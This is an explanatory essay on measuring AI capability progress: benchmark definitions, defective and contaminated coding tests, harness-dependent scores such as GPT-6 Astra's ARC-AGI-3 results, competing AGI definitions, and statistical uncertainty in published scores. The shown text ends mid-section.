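# How confident experts can be about AI capability trends when capabilities are poorly defined

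## What a claim about AI progress rests on

Researchers judge progress in artificial intelligence (AI) mainly by testing systems on sets of tasks and comparing the results over time. Results on nearly all of these tests have risen, and many experts say with confidence that AI systems are becoming more capable and will soon pass some milestone. But these experts disagree about what a capability is. Some mean success on a defined list of tasks, others mean a general ability behind many tasks, and others mean the ability to do a paid job from start to finish. They also disagree about how to turn test results into a measure of overall progress. The confidence that a claim about AI progress deserves depends on the kind of claim and the measurements that support it.

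### Models, benchmarks, scores, trends and forecasts

A model is a computer program that learns its behaviour by training on large amounts of data, rather than following rules programmers wrote for each task. Most of the debate concerns large language models, which read and write text, including program code. Examples from autumn 2026 are OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. People call a model an agent when it works through a long task by itself, running programs and reading their output.

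A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes SWE-bench, one of the best-known programming benchmarks. Its makers collected real problems reported in 12 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, along with the fix a human programmer made for each problem. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a change to the code. Hidden tests then check that change. Some tests fail on the old code and pass if the change fixes the problem. Others passed before and must still pass, to check that the change hasn't broken something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers reviewing each one, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

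A score is the number that the scoring rule produces, most often the percentage of tasks the model completed. A score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified means the model solved 400 of the 500 problems. A trend is the pattern in the scores of successive models over time, which analysts usually summarise by fitting a line. A forecast is a statement about a future score or event, ideally with a date and a probability.

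### Direction, rate and date

The statement "AI systems are getting better at software engineering" can mean that the systems have improved, that they are improving fast, or that they will soon reach a particular level. These claims are about direction, rate and date, and each needs different evidence.

A claim that AI is improving at some kind of work holds if newer systems do more than older ones on tasks that fairly represent that work, under the same conditions, even if nobody knows how much more. But the ability itself must have improved, and scores can rise for other reasons. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce either the human-written fix or exact details of the problem text for some SWE-bench Verified problems. The models had evidently seen those problems in training, which may raise their scores without making them better at the work.

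A claim about the direction of AI progress also has to account for parts of the work that move differently. Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools, has tested AI-written programs for security flaws since July 2025. According to TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*, the programs worked almost perfectly throughout, yet for about a year Veracode saw no marked improvement in their security. The share of secure results then rose from 56% to 62%, largely because models got better at avoiding one common type of flaw. Someone counting only working code would have described that flat year differently from someone counting safe code.

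A claim about the rate of AI progress needs more than a ranking. It needs a scale on which a given gap between scores represents the same difference in capability at the top as at the bottom. The best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, or one percentage point a month. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a later coding benchmark, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, or about seven points a month.

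Neither figure shows how fast AI improved at software engineering. Progress on the older test looked slow partly because the test was flawed. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models had not solved reliably and found that 59.4% had defects that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for a very capable model or person. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but Ganhotra notes that it withdrew the recommendation five months later because about 30% of the tasks in the benchmark's public part were also broken.

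METR, a research group, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Its estimate for the model Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) wrote that the model was better than its predecessors, but that it was hard to say how much better, so the apparent acceleration in METR's chart might have been a statistical accident.

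A date claim says when models will reach a milestone. Lee, for example, writes that if the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every six or seven months, they should manage week-long programming tasks some time in 2027 and month-long ones in 2028. People can agree that such a claim has come true only if they can recognise the milestone when it arrives. The forecaster also needs to know how far off the milestone is and to have some reason to expect the pace to hold. Recognising the milestones in Lee's example would be hard because the most difficult tasks in METR's collection at that time took people about 30 hours, so the test behind the extrapolation could not have confirmed either one.

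Some dated statements are targets rather than forecasts. In the first of two reports titled *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI gave March 2028 as its target for building an automated AI researcher. A target is what a company intends to achieve, but the public can easily take it as a prediction.

Some of the three claims depend on others. Extrapolating to month-long tasks in 2028 relies on an estimated speed of improvement, which presupposes that there has been some improvement. The claim that AI has improved doesn't depend on the estimated speed or the forecast, so it could be right even if the date is wrong by a decade.

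### From the concept to the public statement

A headline about AI's software engineering ability rests on several steps, usually taken by different people. They start with a concept of the ability, choose tasks to represent it, score models on those tasks, place the scores on a scale, fit a trend, extend the trend to a milestone, and tell the public. An error at one step can carry into all the later ones.

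1. Concept. Two people can use the words "software engineering" for different work: one means the repair of a reported fault, the other the whole job, with its colleagues, shifting goals and arguments over whether the result is any good.
2. Tasks. The tasks can leave out most of the concept. All 12 projects behind SWE-bench use a single programming language, Python, and Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), from a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes the majority of benchmarks so far as relatively narrow in scope.
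3. Score. The scoring rule can decide the result. Researchers from Alibaba and several Asian universities built a test of 273 tasks out of difficulties that programmers had run into with AI tools. GPT-6 Astra met 69.9% of the requirements on average, but it met every requirement on only 26.4% of the tasks, according to Arab48's *رغم تقدمها* (2026).
4. Scale. Analysts convert scores from different tests into common units, and the units can look more solid than they are; the numbers on Epoch AI's index, for example, come from a decision to put one model at 130 and another at 150.
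5. Trend. A fitted line depends on which tests and which months go into it. OpenAI's internal index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, while Epoch AI's rose by 14 points a year from late 2024, and the two combine different benchmarks, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out.
6. Milestone. A change in what counts as arrival can move the date by decades: in one large survey of experts the median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, relate.
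7. Public statement. The conditions of a test can drop out on the way to the public, so that a result on one benchmark becomes a verdict on AI as a whole.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, provides a recent example of the last step. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it in September 2026. The model used a particular harness, the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and memory during a test. With the benchmark's standard harness, it scored 62.7%. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day say artificial general intelligence (AGI) was created around that time, perhaps with that model. AGI is roughly AI that can learn and reason as humans do. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, said that even a near-perfect score does not prove AGI.

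### Why the rise in scores leaves room for dispute

The case for confidence begins with how much test scores have risen. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) states that in October its agents had a 46% success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on the coding benchmark FrontierSWE v2, up from 56.3% for the previous version, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than September's GPT-6 Astra on a general index that combines many tests.

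Each of these results could mislead on its own. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's own warning that some of the rise in its agents' success may reflect changes in which tasks researchers choose to give them. But the results come from different organisations using different tasks, and they show a trend in the same direction.

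The agreement extends beyond those three examples. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. The correlation was almost as high, at 0.68, between benchmarks from different subject areas. Scores have also kept rising on harder tests after models neared the maximum on older ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, the best model scored 43.9% in 2020, and by 2025 GPT-4.1 had reached 90.2%, close to the highest score possible given the errors in the questions. Researchers then published a harder exam, Humanity's Last Exam, on which the top score rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026, according to Timothy Lee. One could argue from this record that the dispute over definitions matters little, because newer models do better under any reasonable definition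 of the ability.

Even if all these numbers are accurate, it is unclear what the confidence is about unless someone can say what the scores measure. Epoch AI's index depends on benchmarks agreeing with one another, but Epoch lists the reason they agree as an open question. Perhaps AI companies improve their models in one domain after another, for instance by buying training data for each, and nothing deeper links the gains. Or perhaps there is a general factor, something like IQ in people. Both explanations fit the existing scores, but only a general factor would give much reason to expect improvement on kinds of work that no one has tested yet. Most of the benchmarks also use tasks that are self-contained and easy to check, which tasks in ordinary jobs often aren't, so their agreement may be weaker evidence about the rest of working life than the number of tests suggests.

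"Software engineering" covers tasks at which AI agents succeed at very different rates. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, but at 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Even the ranking of leading models can depend on what one counts. Jaeho Lee showed in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra topped Epoch AI's general index in autumn 2026, while Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead on the software engineering benchmarks taken separately.

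Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. This result is consistent with improvement, since a model can fall short of a fixed standard and still be much closer to it than last year's model was. But a reader who knew only the index could not have told whether the best models were good enough for the job.

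## What counts as a capability

A benchmark records what a model did on one occasion, but a claim about the model's capabilities covers what it can do, including on tasks nobody has given it yet. Anyone who infers capabilities from a benchmark result can therefore overestimate or underestimate them.

### Performance and capability

A model can fail a question that it is able to answer. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists several possible reasons for a single failure: ambiguous wording, an unlucky run of the model, or a scoring program that misread the answer. Testers also often raise a model's score by changing the prompt, either by putting a few solved examples before the question or by asking the model to work through the problem before it answers. The model itself hasn't changed, so the lower score reflected a poor prompt.

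High scores can also mislead. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, did well on a standard set of problems about which of two quantities causes the other, but researchers found that it had largely memorised the set. BERT, an earlier model from Google, scored highly on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but much of this success came from shortcuts, such as answering yes whenever the sentences shared enough words. Its performance fell when researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts give the wrong answer.

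Some researchers build stability into the definition of a capability. In *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a model has a capability if its average score over a range of questions and prompts stays clearly above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. The paper also separates latent capabilities, which the right prompt can bring out, from absent ones, which the model could gain only through more training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) instead uses the probability that a model solves a given problem on one attempt. If that probability is practically zero, the problem is out of the model's reach. If it is above a chosen threshold, the model can solve the problem reliably rather than by lucky guesses.

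Whether a model counts as having a capability can depend on the success rate required. A model that solves a problem on 30% of its attempts fails a 50% threshold, but it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. That model is good enough for a hacker, who can tell immediately whether an attempt has worked, but not for a patient who gets one answer about a drug dose and can't check it.

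Even when a model consistently fails a task, the cause may be a different skill that the task depends on. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) studies models that take in images as well as text. It maps the skills a task depends on, then measures success with no help (natural capability), with correct answers to the preliminary steps supplied (intrinsic capability), and with wrong answers supplied (resilience capability). Suppose a model solves 40% of geometry problems unaided, but 90% when given the lengths marked in the diagram. Its trouble is mostly with reading diagrams, so it would be wrong to call it weak at geometry.

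### What a model would do if it tried

Philosophers have long analysed human abilities with a conditional: a person can do something if she would do it, were she to try. Some have adapted this idea to AI models. Because a model may not try to do anything in the ordinary sense, they count it as trying to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. On this account, a model has a capability if there are some test conditions (a prompt, settings, tools) under which it reliably succeeds whenever it tries.

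A tester checks whether a model is trying to do a task by changing the input. The output should change if the edit matters to the task and stay the same otherwise.

Suppose a tester asks a model for 23 + 34, and it answers 57. If the model is adding, it should answer 58 when the tester replaces 23 with 24, and it should still answer 57 when the tester writes "plus" instead of the symbol. If the prompt had begun with an instruction to answer 57 to every question, the model would give the same correct answer, but it would keep answering 57 after the numbers changed, so it wouldn't be adding. If the prompt had instead asked for a random number between 50 and 60, and the model happened to answer 57, a harmless rewording would probably produce a different number. The tester throws out both of these results because neither is evidence of whether the model can add.

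A full test uses many sums and several prompts, and counts successes only among real attempts. If a model attempts 900 of 1,000 sums and gets 890 right, it can add. If it attempts only 12, that is too few to tell whether it can add, even if all 12 are right.

The same procedure would help with the contaminated coding problems in SWE-bench Verified. A tester could alter a bug so that it needs a different fix. A model that was reciting the published fix would still submit it, which would distinguish it from a model that was repairing the code.

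On this account, a fair comparison tests each model under the conditions that suit it best. These conditions can differ, since a prompt that suits one model may handicap another. This would favour GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 over the much lower score it got with the standard harness. But the higher score may not reflect the model's capability alone. A prompt is clearly a condition of the test, but an elaborate harness that manages the model's memory looks more like part of a new system, in which case the score belongs to the model and harness together. The account leaves this boundary largely to convention, so two people can accept the account and still disagree about which score to quote.

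The account deals well with refusals. Training a model not to produce hate speech, for example, mostly changes how often the model attempts it, and unusual prompts can still elicit it. A model's score on a harmful task may therefore fall because the model is less willing to do the task, even though it still can.

The view that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried works less well in other cases. In translation, almost any change to the input changes the correct output, so a tester has few irrelevant changes to try. If safety training worked so well that no prompt could make a model attempt a task, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, though most people would say it can no longer do the task. The view also doesn't specify how often a model must succeed to count as reliable. It is a good way to decide which results count as evidence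 that a model has an ability, but it gives no unit for measuring how much of the ability the model has.

### From a concept to a measuring instrument

The conditional account takes the task as given. This causes no problems for addition, because everyone agrees on what adding is, but most of the disagreement about an ability like reasoning is over what the task should be.

Social scientists have faced this problem with concepts such as democracy and ideology. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapt a framework from the political scientists Adcock and Collier that separates four things. The background concept is everything people mean by a word. The systematised concept is one explicit definition chosen from those meanings, including what an observer would see if the quality were present. The instrument is the set of questions, graders and scoring rules that puts the definition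 into practice. The measurements are the numbers the instrument produces.

The background concept of "reasoning" includes deducing a conclusion from premises, finding the most likely explanation of some facts, planning several moves ahead and noticing flaws in an argument. No test covers all of that, so researchers have to narrow it. Even mathematical reasoning can be understood in different ways. Wallach and colleagues point out that the benchmark MATH starts from "problem-solving abilities" while FrontierMath starts from what AI might contribute to mathematical research. Researchers also have to decide what to observe. They could define good mathematical reasoning as reaching correct answers, or as producing arguments in which every step is sound. Existing benchmarks do both, and some also look at whether steps are redundant.

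Suppose the team builds an instrument for each definition and gives two models the same 100 problems. Model A answers 80 correctly, but only 50 of its solutions are sound throughout, because it often guesses the right answer after a faulty step. Model B answers 70 correctly, and 65 of its solutions are sound. A leads by 10 points when the team counts correct answers, but B leads by 15 when it counts sound solutions, even though both instruments work as designed. An engineer who needs a number and can check it may prefer A, while a mathematician who needs a proof should prefer B.

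The framework helps people identify what kind of disagreement they are having. If someone objects that the grader misread the notation in ten solutions, the dispute is operational, and the team can settle it by checking the solutions. More data won't settle an objection that sound steps matter more than answers. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) similarly note that a software engineer may test mathematical ability to find out how accurate a model is in one application, while a cognitive scientist may want to know how its thinking resembles a person's.

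Wallach and colleagues say that developers of AI tests often skip the middle step of defining the capability and go straight from a loose word to a set of questions. The definition is then only implicit in the choice of problems and scoring rules, where outsiders can hardly find it. Audits of published benchmarks show how common this is. One remedy is to write the definition down first. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) proposes a structured form for doing so, with a worksheet for checking the result. The form doesn't settle which definition is right, but readers can use it to see that the tests of Model A and Model B measured different things.

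### Competing definitions of general ability

The same problem is larger with artificial general intelligence. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes how the term's meaning narrowed. The term once meant a machine that could do any task a human could, including making coffee or fixing a car. Because robotics lagged behind, many people narrowed it to tasks done at a computer, and later to only the economically valuable ones. There are now four competing kinds of definition.

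François Chollet, a former Google engineer, argued in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. On this view, playing excellent chess after millions of practice games is evidence of skill but not much evidence of intelligence. His ARC-AGI test shows a model a few examples of coloured grids turning into other grids, and the model has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Critics doubt that the test isolates learning efficiency. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist, told Science News in early 2025 that it may only test how well models recognise images. Some models with a great deal of computing power could also generate every possible answer, which would not be efficient learning. OpenAI's o3 cost about $30 per puzzle in an economical setting and about $3,000 in a more expensive one.

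In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grading AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that the comparison is with skilled humans, since employers don't hire people at random. A "competent" AGI would match the 50th percentile of skilled people over a wide range of non-physical tasks, an "expert" one would match the 90th, and a superintelligent one would outperform everyone. The range includes tasks that require thinking about one's own thinking, such as planning and self-evaluation. The paper's 2025 update still put AI at "emerging" AGI, one level below competent. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that Morris and colleagues called current systems "competent" narrow AI. The two ratings are compatible because a system can reach the middle of the skilled range on some tasks without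 doing so on most.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult to count as AGI. It starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human mental abilities into broad and narrow groups based on a century of statistical work on test results. It then adapts tests designed for people to score AI in ten broad domains, each worth ten points.

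| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total scores depend heavily on how the ten domains are weighted. With equal weights, which Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge are only one reasonable choice, the total rose 30 points in the two years from GPT-4 to GPT-5, leaving 43 to go. If storing long-term memories carried 30% of the weight and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44%. If only knowledge, literacy and mathematics counted, it would score 97%. No weighting could put GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 does at least as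 well in all ten domains. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile, since a system could total 90% but score zero for storing memories, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia.

A test made for people may also measure something different in a machine. A person who repeats back a long list of digits shows a good working memory, but a model that still has the list in its prompt may be doing something else. For this reason, *Position* warns against naively applying human tests to machines. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, treats the question as open and adds that decades of validation on humans can't settle it. The audit also finds that the definition doesn't state whether performance in response to a prompt is enough.

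The fourth kind of definition is based on work. In a RAND report that language models largely drafted under researchers' direction, Sarma and colleagues define AGI mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is close to the wording in OpenAI's charter. This definition has the advantage of describing something people care about. Hendrycks and colleagues reject economic value as a criterion because a narrow product such as the iPhone can have plenty of it. That is a strong objection to defining AGI by profit, and OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered such a definition, with a threshold of $100 billion. The objection is weaker against the RAND definition, because the iPhone can't do most economically valuable work.

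Experts can agree about what a system does and still rate it differently. For example, a system might do most office jobs well but forget everything at the end of each day, and it might have needed enormous amounts of practice to learn each job. It could count as AGI by the economic definition. It could score at most 90% on the human test battery, and Chollet would have reason to call it unintelligent. Its place on the DeepMind scale would depend on how many of the tasks require learning.

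Work in 2026 hasn't produced a common definition of AGI. A headline in Agentic Phenomenology's May 2026 digest, *AGI/ASI Frontiers*, reports that DeepMind has published a cognitive taxonomy for AGI with ten domains, which would bring its approach closer to that of Hendrycks and colleagues. People also still use the term loosely in public. On September 6, three days after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, posted that AGI had arrived. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". But Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* points out that Marcus, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, then argued from a different list of ten requirements he had set out in a bet.

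Agreeing on a definition would remove some of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive, but Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

### What researchers count as intelligence

Researchers agree more than these definitions suggest, at least about which words belong in the discussion. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports 303 complete survey responses from researchers in language processing, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields, collected between November 2024 and January 2025. Respondents chose criteria for intelligence from a list of ten, each with a short working definition, and marked which ones the language models of the time lacked.

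Respondents chose generalisation most often (86%), followed by adaptability and reasoning (83% each), acquiring knowledge (79%), solving familiar problems (74%) and planning (70%). Only 23% chose having a body in a physical environment. The choices hardly varied with field, occupation or career stage. When asked about the models, 59% of respondents said that they lacked reasoning, 55% that they lacked adaptability and 54% that they lacked generalisation. Only 29% agreed that the systems were intelligent, though the 16.2% who had building intelligent systems among their research goals were more likely to agree.

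The survey is good evidence that researchers use the same terms, but weaker evidence that they mean the same thing by them. Respondents could only tick a criterion or leave it blank, so two people who both ticked "reasoning" might have disagreed about whether Model A or Model B reasons better. Many others dropped out when they reached the questions about intelligence, and Højer and colleagues take this as a sign that even interested researchers find it hard to specify what they mean. Most respondents worked in universities, and the survey reached them through mailing lists and social media, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field. The answers about what models lack also predate GPT-5 and later models.

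### Whether "capability in general" names anything

One could conclude from these disagreements that "capability in general" doesn't refer to anything measurable. On that view, there are only results on particular tasks under particular conditions, and a total such as 57% is an average whose weights somebody chose. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Science News that there is nothing general about ARC's puzzles and that it doesn't matter whether models have general intelligence. People can find out whether a model is useful for a given purpose, and at what cost, without that concept. Branford and Kraft add that AI companies profit when the public takes a limited technical result as evidence of "reasoning", and they urge scepticism about claims of human-like ability. Such claims may still be true, but the companies' motive to exaggerate is a good reason to ask how they define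 the abilities they claim.

The usual reply is that many useful concepts have vague boundaries and can still be measured. No one can say exactly where good health ends, but a doctor can still tell a marathon runner from a patient in intensive care. Wallach and colleagues note that social scientists have measured contested concepts such as democracy for more than fifty years.

This reply works against anyone who demands a sharp boundary, but less well against a deeper complaint. People may argue over how many centimetres make a man tall, but they agree on which of two men is taller. With general capability, even the ranking can depend on the test. The two tests of mathematical reasoning put the same pair of models in opposite orders, and a more precise threshold for "capable" wouldn't settle which model is ahead. We can safely call one model more capable in general when it does at least as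 well as another on every reasonable definition, as GPT-5 does against GPT-4 across the ten domains. For two leading models with different strengths, there may be no answer to which is more capable until someone specifies the work.

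## How benchmarks are built and whether they measure what they name

Benchmark developers specify the work by defining an ability, collecting tasks, writing the answers or tests, and picking a scoring rule. Users then choose a harness, run the models and report a score. Faults at several of these stages can change a score by more than the gap between two leading models, and some raise scores while others lower them.

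### Defining the ability and choosing the tasks

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a combination of data and a metric that people take to represent a task or a set of abilities. Anyone with access can inspect the data and the metric, but the claim that they represent the ability needs separate evidence. Raji and colleagues objected that benchmark makers often left the ability underspecified.

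Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how common this still was. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, then used a keyword search and a language model to narrow these to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered 21 questions about each.

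Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the ability has many possible definitions or no clear one. About 59% of the papers therefore had a contested definition or none. These shares are approximate because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

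A benchmark's tasks are a sample from a much larger set of possible tasks, and many benchmark makers use what is easy to get. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks relied only on readily available material and another 27.0% relied on it in part. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. AIME, an American mathematics competition, is a popular source of questions. It bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that suit calculation by hand. A model could therefore do well on AIME and still go wrong with larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

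AIME's weakness as a test of mathematics is its low content validity, meaning that its tasks don't cover all the important parts of mathematical ability. Adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't help, because they wouldn't contain awkward numbers either.

### Writing the answers and picking a scoring rule

The tests that grade answers to SWE-bench Verified came from the original software projects, where programmers wrote them to check one specific change. A different but equally good repair can therefore fail. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems in its audit. In 35.5% of them, the tests required details that the problem description did not specify. For example, one set of tests requires a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description did not mention.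 In one of these, the original change fixed three faults and the tests checked all three, but the description given to the model mentioned only one. Another 5.1% of the problems had other defects.

OpenAI chose problems that its model struggled with, so the total of 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It represents 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. A model that solved every problem except these would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so there may have been less than three points left to gain legitimately, rather than 19, which helps explain why progress on the test had slowed.

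OpenAI's later estimate that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken came from a similar audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 defective (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249 (34.1%). Some tests were again too strict, and others were so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in only 4.1%.

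The best score on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3%, or 587 tasks, which is more than the number of sound tasks by either count. If 200 tasks are defective, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of the model's successes were on defective tasks. By the engineers' count, at least 105 were. Each of those could be a good repair that passed despite a bad test, an incomplete repair that a weak test missed, or a repair the model remembered, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

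Answers written by specialists can be wrong as well. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 of these and removed 12, leaving 338 problems in the set. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements, the corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar. The old version was therefore mostly right about which models were better but understated how much mathematics they could do.

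A scoring rule can give misleading scores even when the stored answers are right. The most common rule is exact matching, which gives credit only if the model's answer is identical to the stored one. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks used it for at least some tasks. Under this rule, models can lose points for the form of their answers. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared their rankings of models with those of HELM, an earlier large collection of benchmark results. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks, but only 0.25 on four where the model had to write out an answer that matched a label. They attribute the low correlation to a difference in prompts, since HELM had shown the models worked examples first and they had not. Only three models appeared in both collections, so this comparison is rough.

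### The harness, the run and the report

Some of the largest differences come from the harness. In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays simple games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses a long history so that the model can keep using it.

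| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two scores that people usually quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but that explains little of the gap, which is still 36 points when both harnesses run at maximum effort. The second harness also cost less at that setting, about $17,000 against $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the model scored 34 points higher in the second harness with reasoning switched off than it did in the first at maximum effort.

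Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW admits that its own launch coverage did so. But the earlier model's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. On that harness, the improvement was about 55 points, not 92. Astra is clearly the better player under either comparison, but using the same harness for both models reduces the estimated rate of improvement by more than a third.

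ARC Prize now publishes both results, one to compare models using the same minimal harness and the other to show what each model achieves in practice with the features its company designed for it. Epoch AI draws a similar distinction for coding benchmarks, and warns that tailoring a harness to each model risks tuning the harness to the test. It found that switching harnesses alone changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

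The company that hosts a model can also affect its score. Epoch ran several freely available models through different hosts on GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and every model's score differed between hosts. Some hosts cut answers short, and others rejected requests when they were busy. Epoch counted such errors as wrong answers in this experiment, but avoids doing so in its published scores. Hosts were noticeably worse at running a recent model than an established one. People want scores for a new model as soon as it appears, so the first scores may be too low.

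The configuration of the computer an agent works on can also shift its coding score by several points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models, according to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026). A summary in ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* reports a 6-point difference between the set-ups with the least and most resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for agents. Extra resources, up to three times the specified amount, mostly prevented crashes. Beyond that, agents began to solve tasks they had previously failed, so their scores partly reflected the resources they were given.

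A published score should come with some indication of this variation, but only 16.0% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error from having a limited number of questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 77% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, that is 3 percentage points, so the usual 95% interval extends about 6 points either way. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and settings on one OpenAI model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but none of the differences were statistically significant, so a six-point gain announced as progress could be due to chance.

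Other discrepancies can't be explained because details of the evaluation are missing. In October 2024 Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA-Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch attributed the gap to different settings but couldn't identify which ones, because organisations often don't publish the prompt they used.

### Comparing benchmarks with each other and with the world

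A benchmark with correct answers and a fair harness could still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists check for this by comparing scores across tests. Tests of the same ability should rank people similarly (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should agree less (discriminant validity). Desai and colleagues applied both ideas to AI by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouping the benchmarks by the ability each one names. They set aside eight benchmarks that were saturated or had formatting problems.

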